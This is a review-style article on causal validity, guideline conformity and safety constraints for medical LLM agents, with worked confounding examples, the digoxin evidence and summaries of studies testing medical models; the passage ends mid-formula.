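# Causal and safety constraints on the reasoning of medical LLM agents

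## What makes a clinical recommendation causally valid, and what makes it safe?

A medical agent is a computer system in which a large language model gathers patient information, uses tools and proposes or takes clinical actions over several steps. The language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers give it a memory, access to electronic health records, calculators, literature search and sometimes the ability to write orders. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of such systems, lists triage, diagnosis, treatment planning, prescription checking and patient monitoring between visits among their tasks.

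*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as six cooperating parts (perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and reflection on results). It stresses that the agent never observes the patient's condition directly and must keep estimating it from images, reports and tool outputs. The paper also sorts agents into three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a clinician confirms every decision. At the middle level, the agent breaks up the task and calls tools, and a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts. At the highest level, the agent runs the whole workflow and calls a human only for exceptions, though the paper says no current system fully reaches this level. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (Zhi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent should use Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over the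 patient's possible states after each answer or test result. A language model on its own skips this update and treats the conversation so far as if it were the patient's state.

A drug recommended by a medical LLM agent may not work as the agent's reasoning predicts, which is a failure of causal validity, and it may harm the particular patient, which is a failure of safety. Fluent wording can hide either failure. A recommendation is causally valid when its expected benefit is based on the treatment's effects rather than on what is merely correlated with the treatment.

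### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and the usual notation comes from his work. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) calls the lowest level association and writes it as P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where we observe x. A clinical example is "Among patients who are on this drug, how many die within a year?", which anyone with the records can answer by counting.

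The next level is intervention, P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets x from outside rather than observing it. An example is how many patients like this one would die within a year if we gave them the drug. A randomised trial estimates this directly, because chance alone decides who gets the drug. The top level is the counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), which is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact happened. An example is whether a patient who took the drug and lived would have died without it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels the three levels seeing, doing and imagining, and places ordinary supervised machine learning at the first.

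Pearl's central claim is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. More records of the same kind do not help, because even a hundred million charts only describe what happened to people whom doctors chose to treat.

A treatment recommendation is a claim about the effect of an intervention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), language models learn conditional distributions and linguistic patterns from text and do not directly learn the structures that correspond to do(x). But medical text includes reports of randomised trials, so a model can reproduce a finding about an intervention that someone else established. Similarly, according to *Beyond Correlation* (Bazgir, Habibdoust Lafmajani and Zhang, 2025), language models are good at inferring causal direction from the names of variables, where background knowledge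 supplies the answer, but struggle to tell cause from correlation in observational data. A model may therefore produce a causally valid recommendation, but its output looks the same whether it is based on a trial or only on prescribing habits. The accompanying explanation does not resolve this uncertainty. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) warns that readers can mistake a justification generated along with a recommendation for evidence of benefit, and points out that records contain outcomes only for the treatments patients actually received.

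### Confounding by indication

Confounding by indication is probably the most common reason that associations in medical records differ from the effects of intervening. It arises because sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, an introduction for new researchers, uses the term for cases where whatever led doctors to prescribe the drug, for instance how severe the disease was, is also linked to the outcome.

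In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 patients have a severe form of a disease and 1,000 have a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 800 of the patients with the severe form and 200 of those with the mild form.

| | Severe | Mild | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 240 of 800 died (30%) | 8 of 200 died (4%) | 248 of 1,000 died (24.8%) |
| Did not receive it | 80 of 200 died (40%) | 40 of 800 died (5%) | 120 of 1,000 died (12%) |

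The drug seems to double the risk of death in the last column, but it seems to help in each of the other two. Four in five treated patients had severe disease and four in five untreated patients had mild disease, so the last column mostly compares severe disease with mild disease.

The repair is to compare the two treatments over the same mix of patients. Write t for the treatment, s for severity and Y for death. The crude figure weights each severity group by its share among patients who got that treatment, P(s | t). The adjustment formula replaces that weight with the group's share in the whole population, P(s):

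P(Y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(Y | t, s) P(s)

Half of all patients are severe, so the risk of death if everyone took the drug is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17%. If nobody took it, the risk is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. Among the 2,000 patients, that is 340 deaths if everyone takes the drug and 450 if nobody does. An agent that relied only on the crude association would advise against the drug, even though giving it to everyone would prevent 110 deaths.

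Even the corrected figures don't settle the counterfactual question of how many patients the drug saves. Of every 100 severe patients, 40 would die without the drug and 30 would die with it. The drug might save ten and harm nobody, or it might save all 40 and kill 30 others who would have lived. Both possibilities fit these death rates, so of the 70 who survive with the drug, between 10 and 40 would have died without it. A flawless randomised trial would not narrow that range by itself.

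The formula has a causal interpretation only under three conditions, described in Hernán and Robins's epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). Consistency requires that "the drug" mean a well-defined intervention, the same one that appears in the records. Positivity requires that every severity group include both treated and untreated patients. If the doctors had treated all 1,000 severe patients, the records would not contain the 40% figure for untreated severe patients that the formula needs. Analysts can often check positivity in the data. Exchangeability requires that, within each severity group, the treated and untreated patients would have had the same risk of death under the same treatment. Nobody can check exchangeability, because it concerns what would have happened to treated patients without the drug and to untreated patients with it.

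Without exchangeability, the table's figures for severe patients could arise even if the drug did nothing for severe disease. Suppose that some of these patients are frail, that frailty is missing from the records, and that doctors hesitate to give frail people the drug. Suppose also that 60% of the frail and 20% of the others die, with or without the drug. If 200 of the 800 treated patients and 100 of the 200 untreated ones are frail, then 240 treated and 80 untreated patients die, exactly as in the table. Pearl makes the same point with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. When a third variable affects both treatment and outcome, and the graph has an arrow between every pair of these variables, the data can neither support nor refute the graph, and the estimate depends entirely on the graph's assumptions.

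Routine health data often lack a variable that the formula requires. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a reporting standard for drug research, warns that insurance and billing data may contain little or no information on why a doctor prescribed a drug, what the reasons against it were, or how ill the patient was. Electronic records may hold this information only in free text. Language models could help by turning clinical notes into structured data, but this would only add measured variables, not show that all the necessary ones have been measured.

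### Digoxin, a real case

The heart drug digoxin is a real example of the problem. *Digoxin Use and Adverse Outcomes in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* pooled 22 studies with more than 500,000 participants who had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It found more deaths among those on digoxin, an estimated 19 extra per 1,000 person-years, even after the studies' adjustments. It also noted that patients with more advanced heart failure or harder-to-treat fibrillation are more likely to get the drug. *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) puts the excess mortality across such analyses at 15–38% and lists confounding by indication among the reasons for doubt, along with high doses and inconsistent monitoring of drug levels.

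The 1997 DIG trial, however, randomised 6,800 patients with heart failure to digoxin or placebo and found almost the same mortality in both groups, 34.8% with digoxin and 35.1% with placebo. Fewer patients on digoxin were admitted to hospital for worsening heart failure, 26.8% compared with 34.7% on placebo.

The DIG trial enrolled people with a normal heart rhythm, whereas the observational studies concerned people with atrial fibrillation, so the trial cannot show that those studies were wrong. For people with atrial fibrillation, *Digoxin for atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* could pool only six randomised trials, with 522 participants, on mortality. Its confidence interval, widened to allow for the scarcity of data, ran from a fiftieth of the comparison group's risk to 31 times that risk, so those trials cannot rule out the harm that the observational studies reported. *Cardiac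 glycosides in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction*, a meta-analysis of digoxin and related drugs, excluded observational studies because sicker patients are more likely to be given the drug and adjustment cannot fully remove that bias. Excluding them is defensible in heart failure, where large trials exist. Where they don't, it leaves very little evidence, and an agent that states a confident answer either way has gone beyond that evidence.

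### Causal validity, guideline conformity and safety

Clinicians use clinical guidelines rather than working out the causal evidence afresh for each patient. In these documents, a professional body sets out what to do for patients with a given condition. Guideline conformity is agreement between a recommendation for a patient and the guideline that applies to that patient.

Guidelines usually grade each recommendation on two scales. In the American heart guidelines, the class expresses how strongly the committee recommends a treatment, and the level of evidence, from A down to C, expresses how good the studies are. Digoxin for heart failure still had class I, the strongest, in 2005, eight years after the DIG trial. The committee moved it to class IIa with level of evidence B in 2009 and kept it there in 2013, writing that the drug can be beneficial for reducing hospital admissions. In 2022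 it fell to class IIb, meaning that it "might be considered". Saad and colleagues trace the first downgrade to the committee's view that digoxin compared poorly with newer drugs and had a narrow margin between benefit and harm. A class therefore reflects the alternatives as well as the treatment's own effect, and an agent cannot infer an effect size from it. A low grade for evidence does not mean a small effect either. The review of trials in atrial fibrillation found 65% more serious adverse events with digoxin and rated the evidence for that figure "very low quality".

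Causal validity, conformity and safety come apart in practice, and digoxin supplies most of the cases.

A recommendation can be causally valid even if no guideline supports it. The Dig-RHD trial randomised 1,769 patients in India with symptomatic rheumatic heart disease, in which an earlier streptococcal infection has damaged the heart valves. Death or new or worsening heart failure occurred in 31.4% of patients on digoxin and 35.5% of those on placebo. About 70% of the participants had atrial fibrillation or flutter, and they benefited more than the rest. This fits poorly with the pooled observational studies, though the trial's outcome was not death alone. If an agent recommends digoxin to such a patient, a randomised trial supports it, but there is no recommendation specific to the disease. Saad and colleagues call for one.

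The reverse also happens. In 2005 an agent could have recommended digoxin to a heart failure patient to prolong the patient's life. The drug would have matched a class I recommendation, but the largest trial had found no survival benefit.

A recommendation can have both a causal basis and a guideline's support and still endanger the patient. The kidneys excrete roughly 70% of digoxin, so its concentration can rise sharply when they fail, and the gap between a useful and a toxic concentration is narrow. The usual dose may therefore poison a patient whose heart failure fits the guideline but whose kidney function has collapsed since the last visit. A patient condition that makes a treatment unsafe or inadvisable is called a contraindication. Dig-RHD excluded patients with kidney insufficiency, so its result doesn't show that digoxin is safe for them. An agent can easily avoid contraindications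 without meeting the other two requirements, for example by prescribing an inert pill, which no guideline supports and which doesn't help the patient.

Safety limits need their own causal evidence. Later analyses of the DIG trial lowered the target digoxin concentration to 0.5–0.9 nanograms per millilitre. In one of them, mortality was 6.3 percentage points lower than on placebo among men at 0.5–0.8, and 11.8 points higher among men at 1.2 or above. But the trial randomised people to digoxin or placebo, not to a concentration. Poor kidney function raises the concentration and independently raises the risk of death, so some of that gap may again be confounding. The lower target is still a sensible precaution, and low-dose digoxin was well tolerated in the 2026 DECISION trial, which used that target.

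### Hard and soft constraints

Any constraint on an agent has to be implemented somewhere in the system. A hard constraint is a limit that no gain elsewhere can offset, while a soft constraint is a penalty or instruction that a large enough gain can outweigh or that the model can ignore.

Let U(a) be the estimated benefit of an action a and V(a) the degree to which it breaks a rule. A soft constraint picks the action with the highest U(a) − λV(a), where λ is the weight given to violations. If the penalty for breaking the rule is 5 and the forbidden action's estimated benefit is 6 higher than that of the best permitted action, the system takes the forbidden action. A hard constraint removes every action with V(a) > 0 before comparing the rest. Raising λ makes the soft constraint stricter, but a large enough overestimate of U can still outweigh the penalty, and confounded records can produce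 such overestimates.

The system in the sepsis paper mentioned above restricts the language model to an explicit vocabulary of clinical actions, so the model cannot output an action outside it. The system uses evidence about outcomes to select among the model's proposals, not to train the model further. Only the vocabulary is a hard constraint. The model can still choose a wrong dose if that dose is in the vocabulary, and the system still has to trade off imitating clinicians against seeking better outcomes.

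A constraint can act in five places. An example that applies to all five is the rule that patients whose kidney function is below a set threshold should not receive a standard dose of digoxin.

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it begins, but the model may not follow it. In the study of causal caution, a prompt to self-correct brought the models' caution about causal claims back to rates between 71.4% and 100%. But other context had suppressed that caution in the first place, and more text could suppress it again.

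One can instead supply the rule as context, for example by retrieving the relevant guideline page and the latest kidney result and adding both to the model's input. Zhi and colleagues classify agents that work from retrieved sources separately from agents that rely on knowledge stored in the model. Retrieval gives the model better information and lets a reader check the source, but the constraint stays soft because the model can still make a recommendation that contradicts the guideline.

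Training builds the rule into the model itself, through examples or through rewards and penalties (a later section discusses how far this can go). This changes the model's tendencies, so it may break the rule far less often, but it does not rule out further violations.

A rule engine, by contrast, is a program that applies fixed rules to the patient state, the structured set of facts about a patient, and always returns the same result for the same input. A rule on digoxin and kidney function could come from an executable guideline, which is a guideline rewritten as rules that a program can run. The constraint is hard if the agent cannot bypass the engine. Zhi and colleagues describe a type of agent that takes this approach furthest, in which predefined workflows or decision trees fix the steps and the language model mainly handles the conversation.

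The last place to put a constraint is between the agent's recommendation and the patient, as a check on the output. A program that blocks any digoxin order when kidney function is below the threshold is a hard constraint. A second language model that scores the order, an LLM judge, is a soft one, since it can err in the same ways as the first. Requiring a clinician to approve the order is also a gate, but its reliability depends on how much attention the clinician can spare. Bazgir and colleagues want permission gates of this kind for high-stakes actions.

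Hard constraints depend on accurate patient data. A rule engine or a blocking program acts on the kidney result in the patient state, so if that result is missing, out of date or made up, the rule does not protect the patient even when it runs correctly.

### A system whose limits rest on prompts

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) built an agent that uses the weakest of these forms, as they state in *From Passive to Proactive*. The system interviews patients before they see a doctor, decides which hospital department they need, and writes up the chief complaint, history of present illness and past history. Eight language-model agents share the work, including one that plays the patient during testing. A Monitor scores 13 subtasks, such as allergy history, from 0 to 1 and keeps each one open until its score reaches 0.85. A Controller picks the next subtask, and other agents phrase the questions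 and update the record.

The safety measures are instructions in the prompts. They tell the patient-questioning and record-keeping agents not to invent or infer medical facts, not to ask leading questions, and to admit uncertainty where information is incomplete. The prompts also contain examples of good and bad behaviour. Yu and colleagues concede that the architecture does not enforce these instructions. They did no systematic adversarial testing, and built neither a dedicated detector for fabricated content nor a layer to block inappropriate questions before they reach a patient. They regard architectural safeguards as essential before clinical use.

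On 1,372 records from a Chinese medical website, the system chose the right main department in 87.0% of cases and the right sub-specialty in 80.5%. Eighteen physicians rated samples of the written histories between 4.48 and 4.69 out of 5 on average. These results are good, but there are reasons to discount both. The team's own triage model helped select the records. A record stayed in automatically if the model agreed with the original department, and a professional reviewed the rest. This probably made the test set easier. The patients were also simulated, so they didn't ramble, panic or leave things out as real patients do.

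The ratings are even weaker evidence of whether the agents obeyed the instruction not to invent information. The physicians judged 40 cases, and for each they saw the finished text but only five of the twenty dialogue turns. In the case that the paper prints, the patient denies chronic disease and reports always having been healthy. The past history then states that the patient has had no surgery and has no known drug or food allergies, though the printed excerpt contains no question about either. The system may well have asked in turns that the paper leaves out, but the physicians could hardly have told from the turns they saw, and all nine who rated this past history gave it 5 out of 5. If such an entry were invented for a patient who did have a drug allergy, a later rule against prescribing that drug would not block the prescription, because the allergy would not be on file.

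## Where do medical models go wrong without added constraints?

Most published tests of medical models give the model little more than a prompt, so they show how an agent would behave without firmer constraints. The models do best on rules that apply to everyone with a diagnosis, and worse when the right answer depends on a particular fact about the patient. This pattern appears in tests from both 2024 and 2026.

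### Abdominal pain in hospital records

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test using the records of 2,400 real patients who came to a Boston hospital with acute abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). The models at first saw only the history of the present illness, and then had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans until they were ready to give a diagnosis and treatment plan. The database's terms of use barred sending records to OpenAI or Google, so the team tested three open models built on Meta's Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

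All the guidelines recommend a physical examination, preferably as the first step. Llama 2 Chat requested one for 98.1% of patients, OASST for 87.7%, and WizardLM for only 63.9%. OASST was the best of the three at ordering laboratory tests, but it requested pancreatic enzymes, a basic test for pancreatitis, for 56.5% of patients with the disease. It correctly diagnosed 44.1% of the patients with pancreatitis.

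Hager and colleagues scored each model's treatment recommendations only on patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly and who had received the treatment. Llama 2 Chat recommended removing the appendix in 97.5% of the 603 appendicitis cases that qualified. But the models rarely recommended removing part of the colon when diverticulitis had perforated it, or draining infected dead tissue in pancreatitis. A model can recommend an appendectomy from the diagnosis alone, but to recommend the colon operation it also has to identify the patient's perforation and change the plan.

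The models also misread the facts on which such a change would depend. The team gave them laboratory results along with the normal range and asked whether each result was below, within or above it. OASST classified 77.2% of the high results correctly, Llama 2 Chat 50.1% and WizardLM 24.1%. Accuracy also varied with the order in which the team presented the information, which has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points and lowered WizardLM's on cholecystitis by 10.6.

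The comparison with physicians was much smaller than the main test. Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients with full information. The doctors in training, who worked in Germany, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor reached 92.5%. The models, which now included two trained on medical text, scored 16 to 25 points below the doctors' average on the same cases. No doctor did the harder task of deciding what information to request. On the full set of cases, the three general models each scored 11 to 13 points lower on that task than with full information. Llama 2 Chat, for example, fell from 58.8% to 45.5%.

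Newer models diagnose far better. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) reports a similar test drawn from the same hospital's records, with 10,000 cases in 19 diagnostic classes. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% when it had to request information and 88.7% when it received everything at once. A much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 2B, scored 82.0% with full information but only 51.3% when it had to request it, so gathering information is still a separate skill that a model can lack. The confidence intervals imply that the full-information results cover about 2,400 cases, so the two settings probably don't use the same cases and the gaps between them are approximate. The mix of diseases also differs from that of Hager and colleagues, so the two studies' figures can't be compared directly.

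These scores cover only diagnosis, so they don't show whether a model that names the right disease also orders the tests and treatments that the guideline requires. Evaluations based on old records can also be easier than real practice, because the records were written after the events. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a related evaluation of newer agents, reports that in 164 of 546 admissions, the patient history given to one agent at the start contained information about the patient's course in the emergency department. That information could give an agent hints about what the doctors had found or done.

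Models still seem to have trouble with new evidence about a patient. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) finds that they do not reliably revise their judgments as a case develops. In one of its tests, models receive data from 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission to intensive care and predict at each point whether the patient will start a continuous infusion of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, within the next day. An agent that follows a patient over several steps has to make such revisions repeatedly.

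### Questions generated from a WHO handbook

Hospital cases test only the parts of a guideline that those patients need. In *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) set out to cover a whole guideline, the World Health Organization's handbook on childhood illness, which has 80 pages of flowcharts and checklists for the care of children up to age five.

They first turned the handbook into a graph with more than 200 nodes: 31 conditions, 79 symptoms, 84 treatments, 15 follow-up schedules and 4 levels of severity. More than 300 edges link symptoms to the conditions they indicate, and conditions to their treatment, follow-up and severity. Software and language models could not reliably extract the branching logic of the flowcharts, so a team physician who had practiced for over 15 years built the graph by hand.

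A program then writes multiple-choice questions by following the edges. For example, the condition "very severe disease" has an edge to the treatment "give first dose of intramuscular antibiotics". The program picks one of four sentence templates and a random age within the range for that condition, and asks which treatment a child of that age should get. The linked treatment is the correct answer, and the program draws three wrong answers at random from other treatments for the same age group. Because the wording, ages and wrong answers vary, a model is unlikely to have seen the exact question in training, though it may well have seen the handbook, which is public.

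The team generated 432 questions this way and put them to five models without further training. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All questions | Symptom to condition | Condition to symptom | Treatment | Severity | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 68.5% | 54.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 67.7% | 54.0% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 71.0% | 81.4% | 74.6% | 63.9% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
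| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.0% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 44.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.0% | 64.4% | 50.0% | 44.6% | 46.0% | 41.4% |

Every model was better at recognising a condition from a symptom than at choosing its treatment, by 12 to 21 points. MedGemma-4B, the only one trained specifically for medicine, came last overall, probably because it is by far the smallest. Scores for severity and follow-up were lower still in most cases, but they are based on only 37 and 29 questions, with margins of error of about 15 to 17 points either way. Wording also affected accuracy, which fell to between 14% and 57%, depending on the model, when the question asked when a child should "return for follow-up".

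Some of the models' apparent errors may come from flaws in the test. In one printed example, a 21-month-old child has convulsions, and the correct answer is "very severe disease". Two of the supposedly wrong options are "severe pneumonia or very severe disease" and "very severe febrile disease with no malaria risk". The handbook treats convulsions as a general danger sign, which leads to the first of those classifications if the child also has a cough and the second if the child also has a fever. The program selects wrong answers by type and age, which doesn't guarantee that they are wrong. The physician who built the graph also reviewed the questions, and no second clinician checked either.

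The severity scores are also hard to interpret, because the handbook marks urgency with colours while the graph uses the words severe, moderate, mild and none. A model might therefore judge a condition's urgency correctly but choose a different word from the physician's. The treatment scores are firmer evidence because they rest on 130 questions about things the handbook states outright.

### Blood thinners and diets

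Two studies from 2026 asked popular chatbots for advice that a guideline covers, and their results look very different.

Patients who take blood thinners usually have to stop taking them before a doctor puts a needle near the spine. Blood trapped in the spinal canal can cause permanent nerve damage, but a long break from the drug raises the risk of a clot or stroke. The 2025 edition of the American Society of Regional Anesthesia and Pain Medicine's guideline bases the waiting time on the drug, the dose, kidney function and the procedure. In *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Willson, Thind and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 fictional cases and asked ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 when each patient should stop and restart the drug.

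| Answer | ChatGPT 5.3 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the guideline exactly | 64% | 62% |
| Waiting time too short (dangerous) | 20% | 12% |
| Waiting time too long | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time | 16% | 4% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in dangerous answers (ten against six out of 50), but not the difference in overlong waits. ChatGPT never erred on the side of caution, so a clinician could not treat its errors as a safety margin. Three reviewers put the same questions to the models from separate devices, and Gemini's answers differed significantly between reviewers, so two doctors with the same patient might get different waiting times. Asking each model beforehand whether it was familiar with the 2025 guideline did not prevent the errors.

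Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*, found much higher conformity. They wrote 36 cases of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and asked four chatbots for dietary advice. Three reviewers scored each answer against a seven-item checklist without knowing which chatbot had written it. ChatGPT averaged 7.00, Claude 6.97, DeepSeek 6.94 and Qwen 6.44.

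Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. An average out of seven gives partial credit, while a waiting time is either right or wrong. If Qwen had to satisfy all seven items to pass, it would pass in 24 of 36 cases (67%), close to the results for blood thinners. ChatGPT would still pass every time. Both studies tested ChatGPT, about two months apart, so a difference between companies' models can't explain why it did so much better on diets, although its version may have changed in between.

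The way the researchers asked probably mattered more. The cirrhosis prompt asked for daily protein intake, meal pattern and any food restrictions, which are all on the checklist. The team also turned on web search and extended reasoning wherever a chatbot offered them. Willson and colleagues gave no examples and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. They note that users can't easily tell whether a chatbot has looked anything up.

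The tasks also differ in how much they depend on the individual patient. Cirrhosis guidelines recommend roughly 1.2 to 1.5 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight per day, whether or not the patient has complications, so a model can state that range and multiply by the patient's weight. For blood thinners, it has to combine several patient facts to get one exact time, and overlooking one kidney result can make the answer dangerous.

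Qwen's errors suggest that the age of a rule also matters. Nearly all of them involved patients who had recovered from hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function caused by liver failure. Doctors used to restrict protein for such patients, but current guidelines advise against doing so routinely because it can worsen muscle loss. Qwen made a major dietary error in 11 of these 12 cases, and the reviewers judged eight of its answers potentially harmful. Its training text presumably contains many statements of the old rule, which it could reproduce just by associating the disease with protein restriction. The blood thinner guideline was also new, but Willson and colleagues did not report whether the wrong times matched an earlier edition. These explanations can't be ranked yet, because nobody has tested the same model on the same cases while changing only the prompt, the search setting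 or the age of the guideline.

Even the good results may somewhat overstate how well the models perform. The cirrhosis reviewers helped design the cases and the checklist, and the team refined the detailed scoring rules after collecting the answers but before the final blinded scoring. The patients were simulated, with all the relevant facts in a short summary.

### What would happen if the patient stopped smoking?

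A model can follow a guideline without understanding why the treatment works, because the guideline's committee has already weighed the causal evidence. Researchers have written questions to test causal reasoning at Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, wrote 99 such questions, 33 per level, about eight common blood tests. In the set on HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, an association question compares smokers with non-smokers, an intervention question asks how a patient's HbA1c would change if she stopped smoking, and a counterfactual question asks whether it would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked. OpenAI's o1 and the small open model Llama 3.2 answered all 99 questions, and four medically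 trained raters judged the answers.

A majority of raters accepted 45 of the 66 answers about association, 60 of 66 about interventions and 54 of 66 about counterfactuals. The models therefore did worse on counterfactuals than on interventions, but worst on association. The drop from interventions to counterfactuals came mainly from Llama, whose score for agreement with the raters fell from 0.90 to 0.77, while o1's stayed at 0.92. The paper's accuracy measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, also shows no drop for o1, at 0.84 for both levels. However, the team calculated this measure by comparing each rater's verdict with the majority's, so it reflects agreement among the raters at least as much as the model's accuracy.

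The paper reports an agreement of only 0.04 on counterfactual questions with the answer "altered outcome", but this is probably less alarming than it looks, because models sometimes gave different labels to the same conclusion. When asked about the patient who had never smoked, o1 answered "altered outcome" and Llama answered "decrease", but both explained that her HbA1c would probably have been lower. Bhasuran and colleagues acknowledge that their small set of permitted answers may have created ambiguity.

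High marks on intervention questions don't show that the models reasoned from causes, since textbooks describe the effects of stopping smoking. The raters may also have rewarded a plausible mechanism rather than a correct prediction. All four raters accepted both Llama's answer that stopping smoking would lower LDL cholesterol and o1's answer that smoking has no direct, immediate effect on it, though these answers would give a patient quite different expectations.

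### Counterfactual questions about HIV drugs

Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026) moved from laboratory tests to treatment in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 write 60 yes-or-no questions, 20 per level, about HIV drugs, their interactions with other drugs and their side effects. The two models also supplied the reference answers. Seven model versions from five families then answered each question five times.

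The team measured agreement using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Large models mostly repeated their own answers, with kappas from 0.62 to 0.96, and were only slightly less consistent on counterfactual questions. Agreement with the reference answers was much lower, between 0.15 and 0.41 overall, and fell by about 0.24 on average from the association level to the counterfactual level. On the scale where 0.5 is chance, one version of the open model Mixtral scored 0.82 on association, 0.80 on intervention and 0.58 on counterfactuals. GPT-4o followed this pattern less closely, scoring 0.67, 0.75 and 0.66.

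But the reference answers are not reliable enough to show that the models got worse at reasoning. One question is whether the risk of muscle damage rises when a patient who takes the HIV drug bictegravir and has a history of muscle disease starts the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. The reference answer is no, because the two drugs do not interact, but the tested models answered yes in 47 of 50 attempts. Several of the study's experts pointed out that atorvastatin can damage muscle without any interaction, so the reference answer is probably wrong.

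Another reference answer confuses cause and effect. A patient with epilepsy starts the anti-seizure drug phenytoin while on an HIV drug and then has seizures. The question is whether the patient would have avoided them without phenytoin, or with an alternative anti-seizure drug. The reference answer is yes, because the HIV drug lowers the concentration of phenytoin. That could be a reason to choose an alternative, but it is no reason to think that a patient with epilepsy would have been better off with no anti-seizure drug at all. The question combines stopping phenytoin and replacing it, as if they were the same change. The patient also took phenytoin because of seizures, so this is confounding by indication in a single case.

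Six experts in medicine and pharmacy rated the questions, answers and explanations from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.55 for association, 3.34 for intervention and 3.37 for counterfactuals, so the small decline came between association and intervention. Agreement among the experts fell at each level, from 0.54 to 0.46 to 0.33 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This is not surprising, because even a perfect randomised trial leaves many counterfactual questions about individuals open. A cleaner test would change one fact in a case where the correct answer is known before and after the change, as benchmarks of counterfactual pairs do.

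Prosperi and colleagues also repeated the questions with a relevant document attached, such as an HIV guideline or a paper on drug interactions. The models became less consistent. GPT-4o's agreement with itself fell from 0.77 to 0.68, and Llama 3.3's fell from 0.96 to 0.78. A guideline in the context can therefore change a model's answers without making them stable. The models' agreement with the reference answers did not improve either, but those references are so poor that this doesn't prove the documents made the answers worse. Llama also cited a guideline website in every explanation it wrote for the reference answers, although it had no internet access, so such citations are not evidence that a model consulted anything.

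### Models trained on hospital records

Language models can repeat trial findings from their training text, which models trained directly on hospital records cannot do. The models in the next two studies are not language models, but a medical agent could call one as a tool.

*Auditing Black-Box Trends* examines Lag-Llama and Chronos-T5, which forecast series of numerical measurements rather than text. It compares the models' predictions under different treatments with those of a separate reference model, and calls the distance between them the Causal Hallucination Score. Both models fit the records well, but they linked vasopressors with higher mortality. This is confounding by indication, since doctors give these drugs to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low. A planning agent that mistook this link for the drugs' effect would withhold them from the patients who need them most.

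The reference model estimated a small effect in the expected direction, +0.005. Its developers adjusted for patients' differing chances of treatment and tested the estimate with a second statistical method and a placebo check. But the reference model also learned from observational data, so unmeasured differences between patients could distort its estimate too. A high score therefore shows that a forecaster's estimate differs from a better-adjusted one, not necessarily that it is wrong.

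*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) describes an error in the opposite direction. It studies two models that learn from past intensive care records how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. MedDT learns to imitate clinicians and takes into account the doses they gave earlier. HCT-RL never receives earlier doses as input. Its training also gives less weight to actions that were common in the records and penalises high value estimates for actions that were rare or absent.

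MedDT scored better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its average squared error in predicting the clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated benefit to patients was slightly higher. But both measures depend on the same historical records, so a model can score well by copying a harmful pattern in them.

Ren and Liao therefore devised what they call a Counterfactual Clinical Audit. Its main test concerns lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues don't get enough oxygen. Sepsis guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so a higher level should generally lead to more treatment. For each patient in the test set, the pair replaced all the lactate values over 24 hours with one fixed level and left everything else as it was. They did this for 15 levels, from low to extremely high, and calculated the average treatment intensity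 at each level ℓ:

Ā(ℓ) = average over patients of √(fluid dose² + vasopressor dose²)

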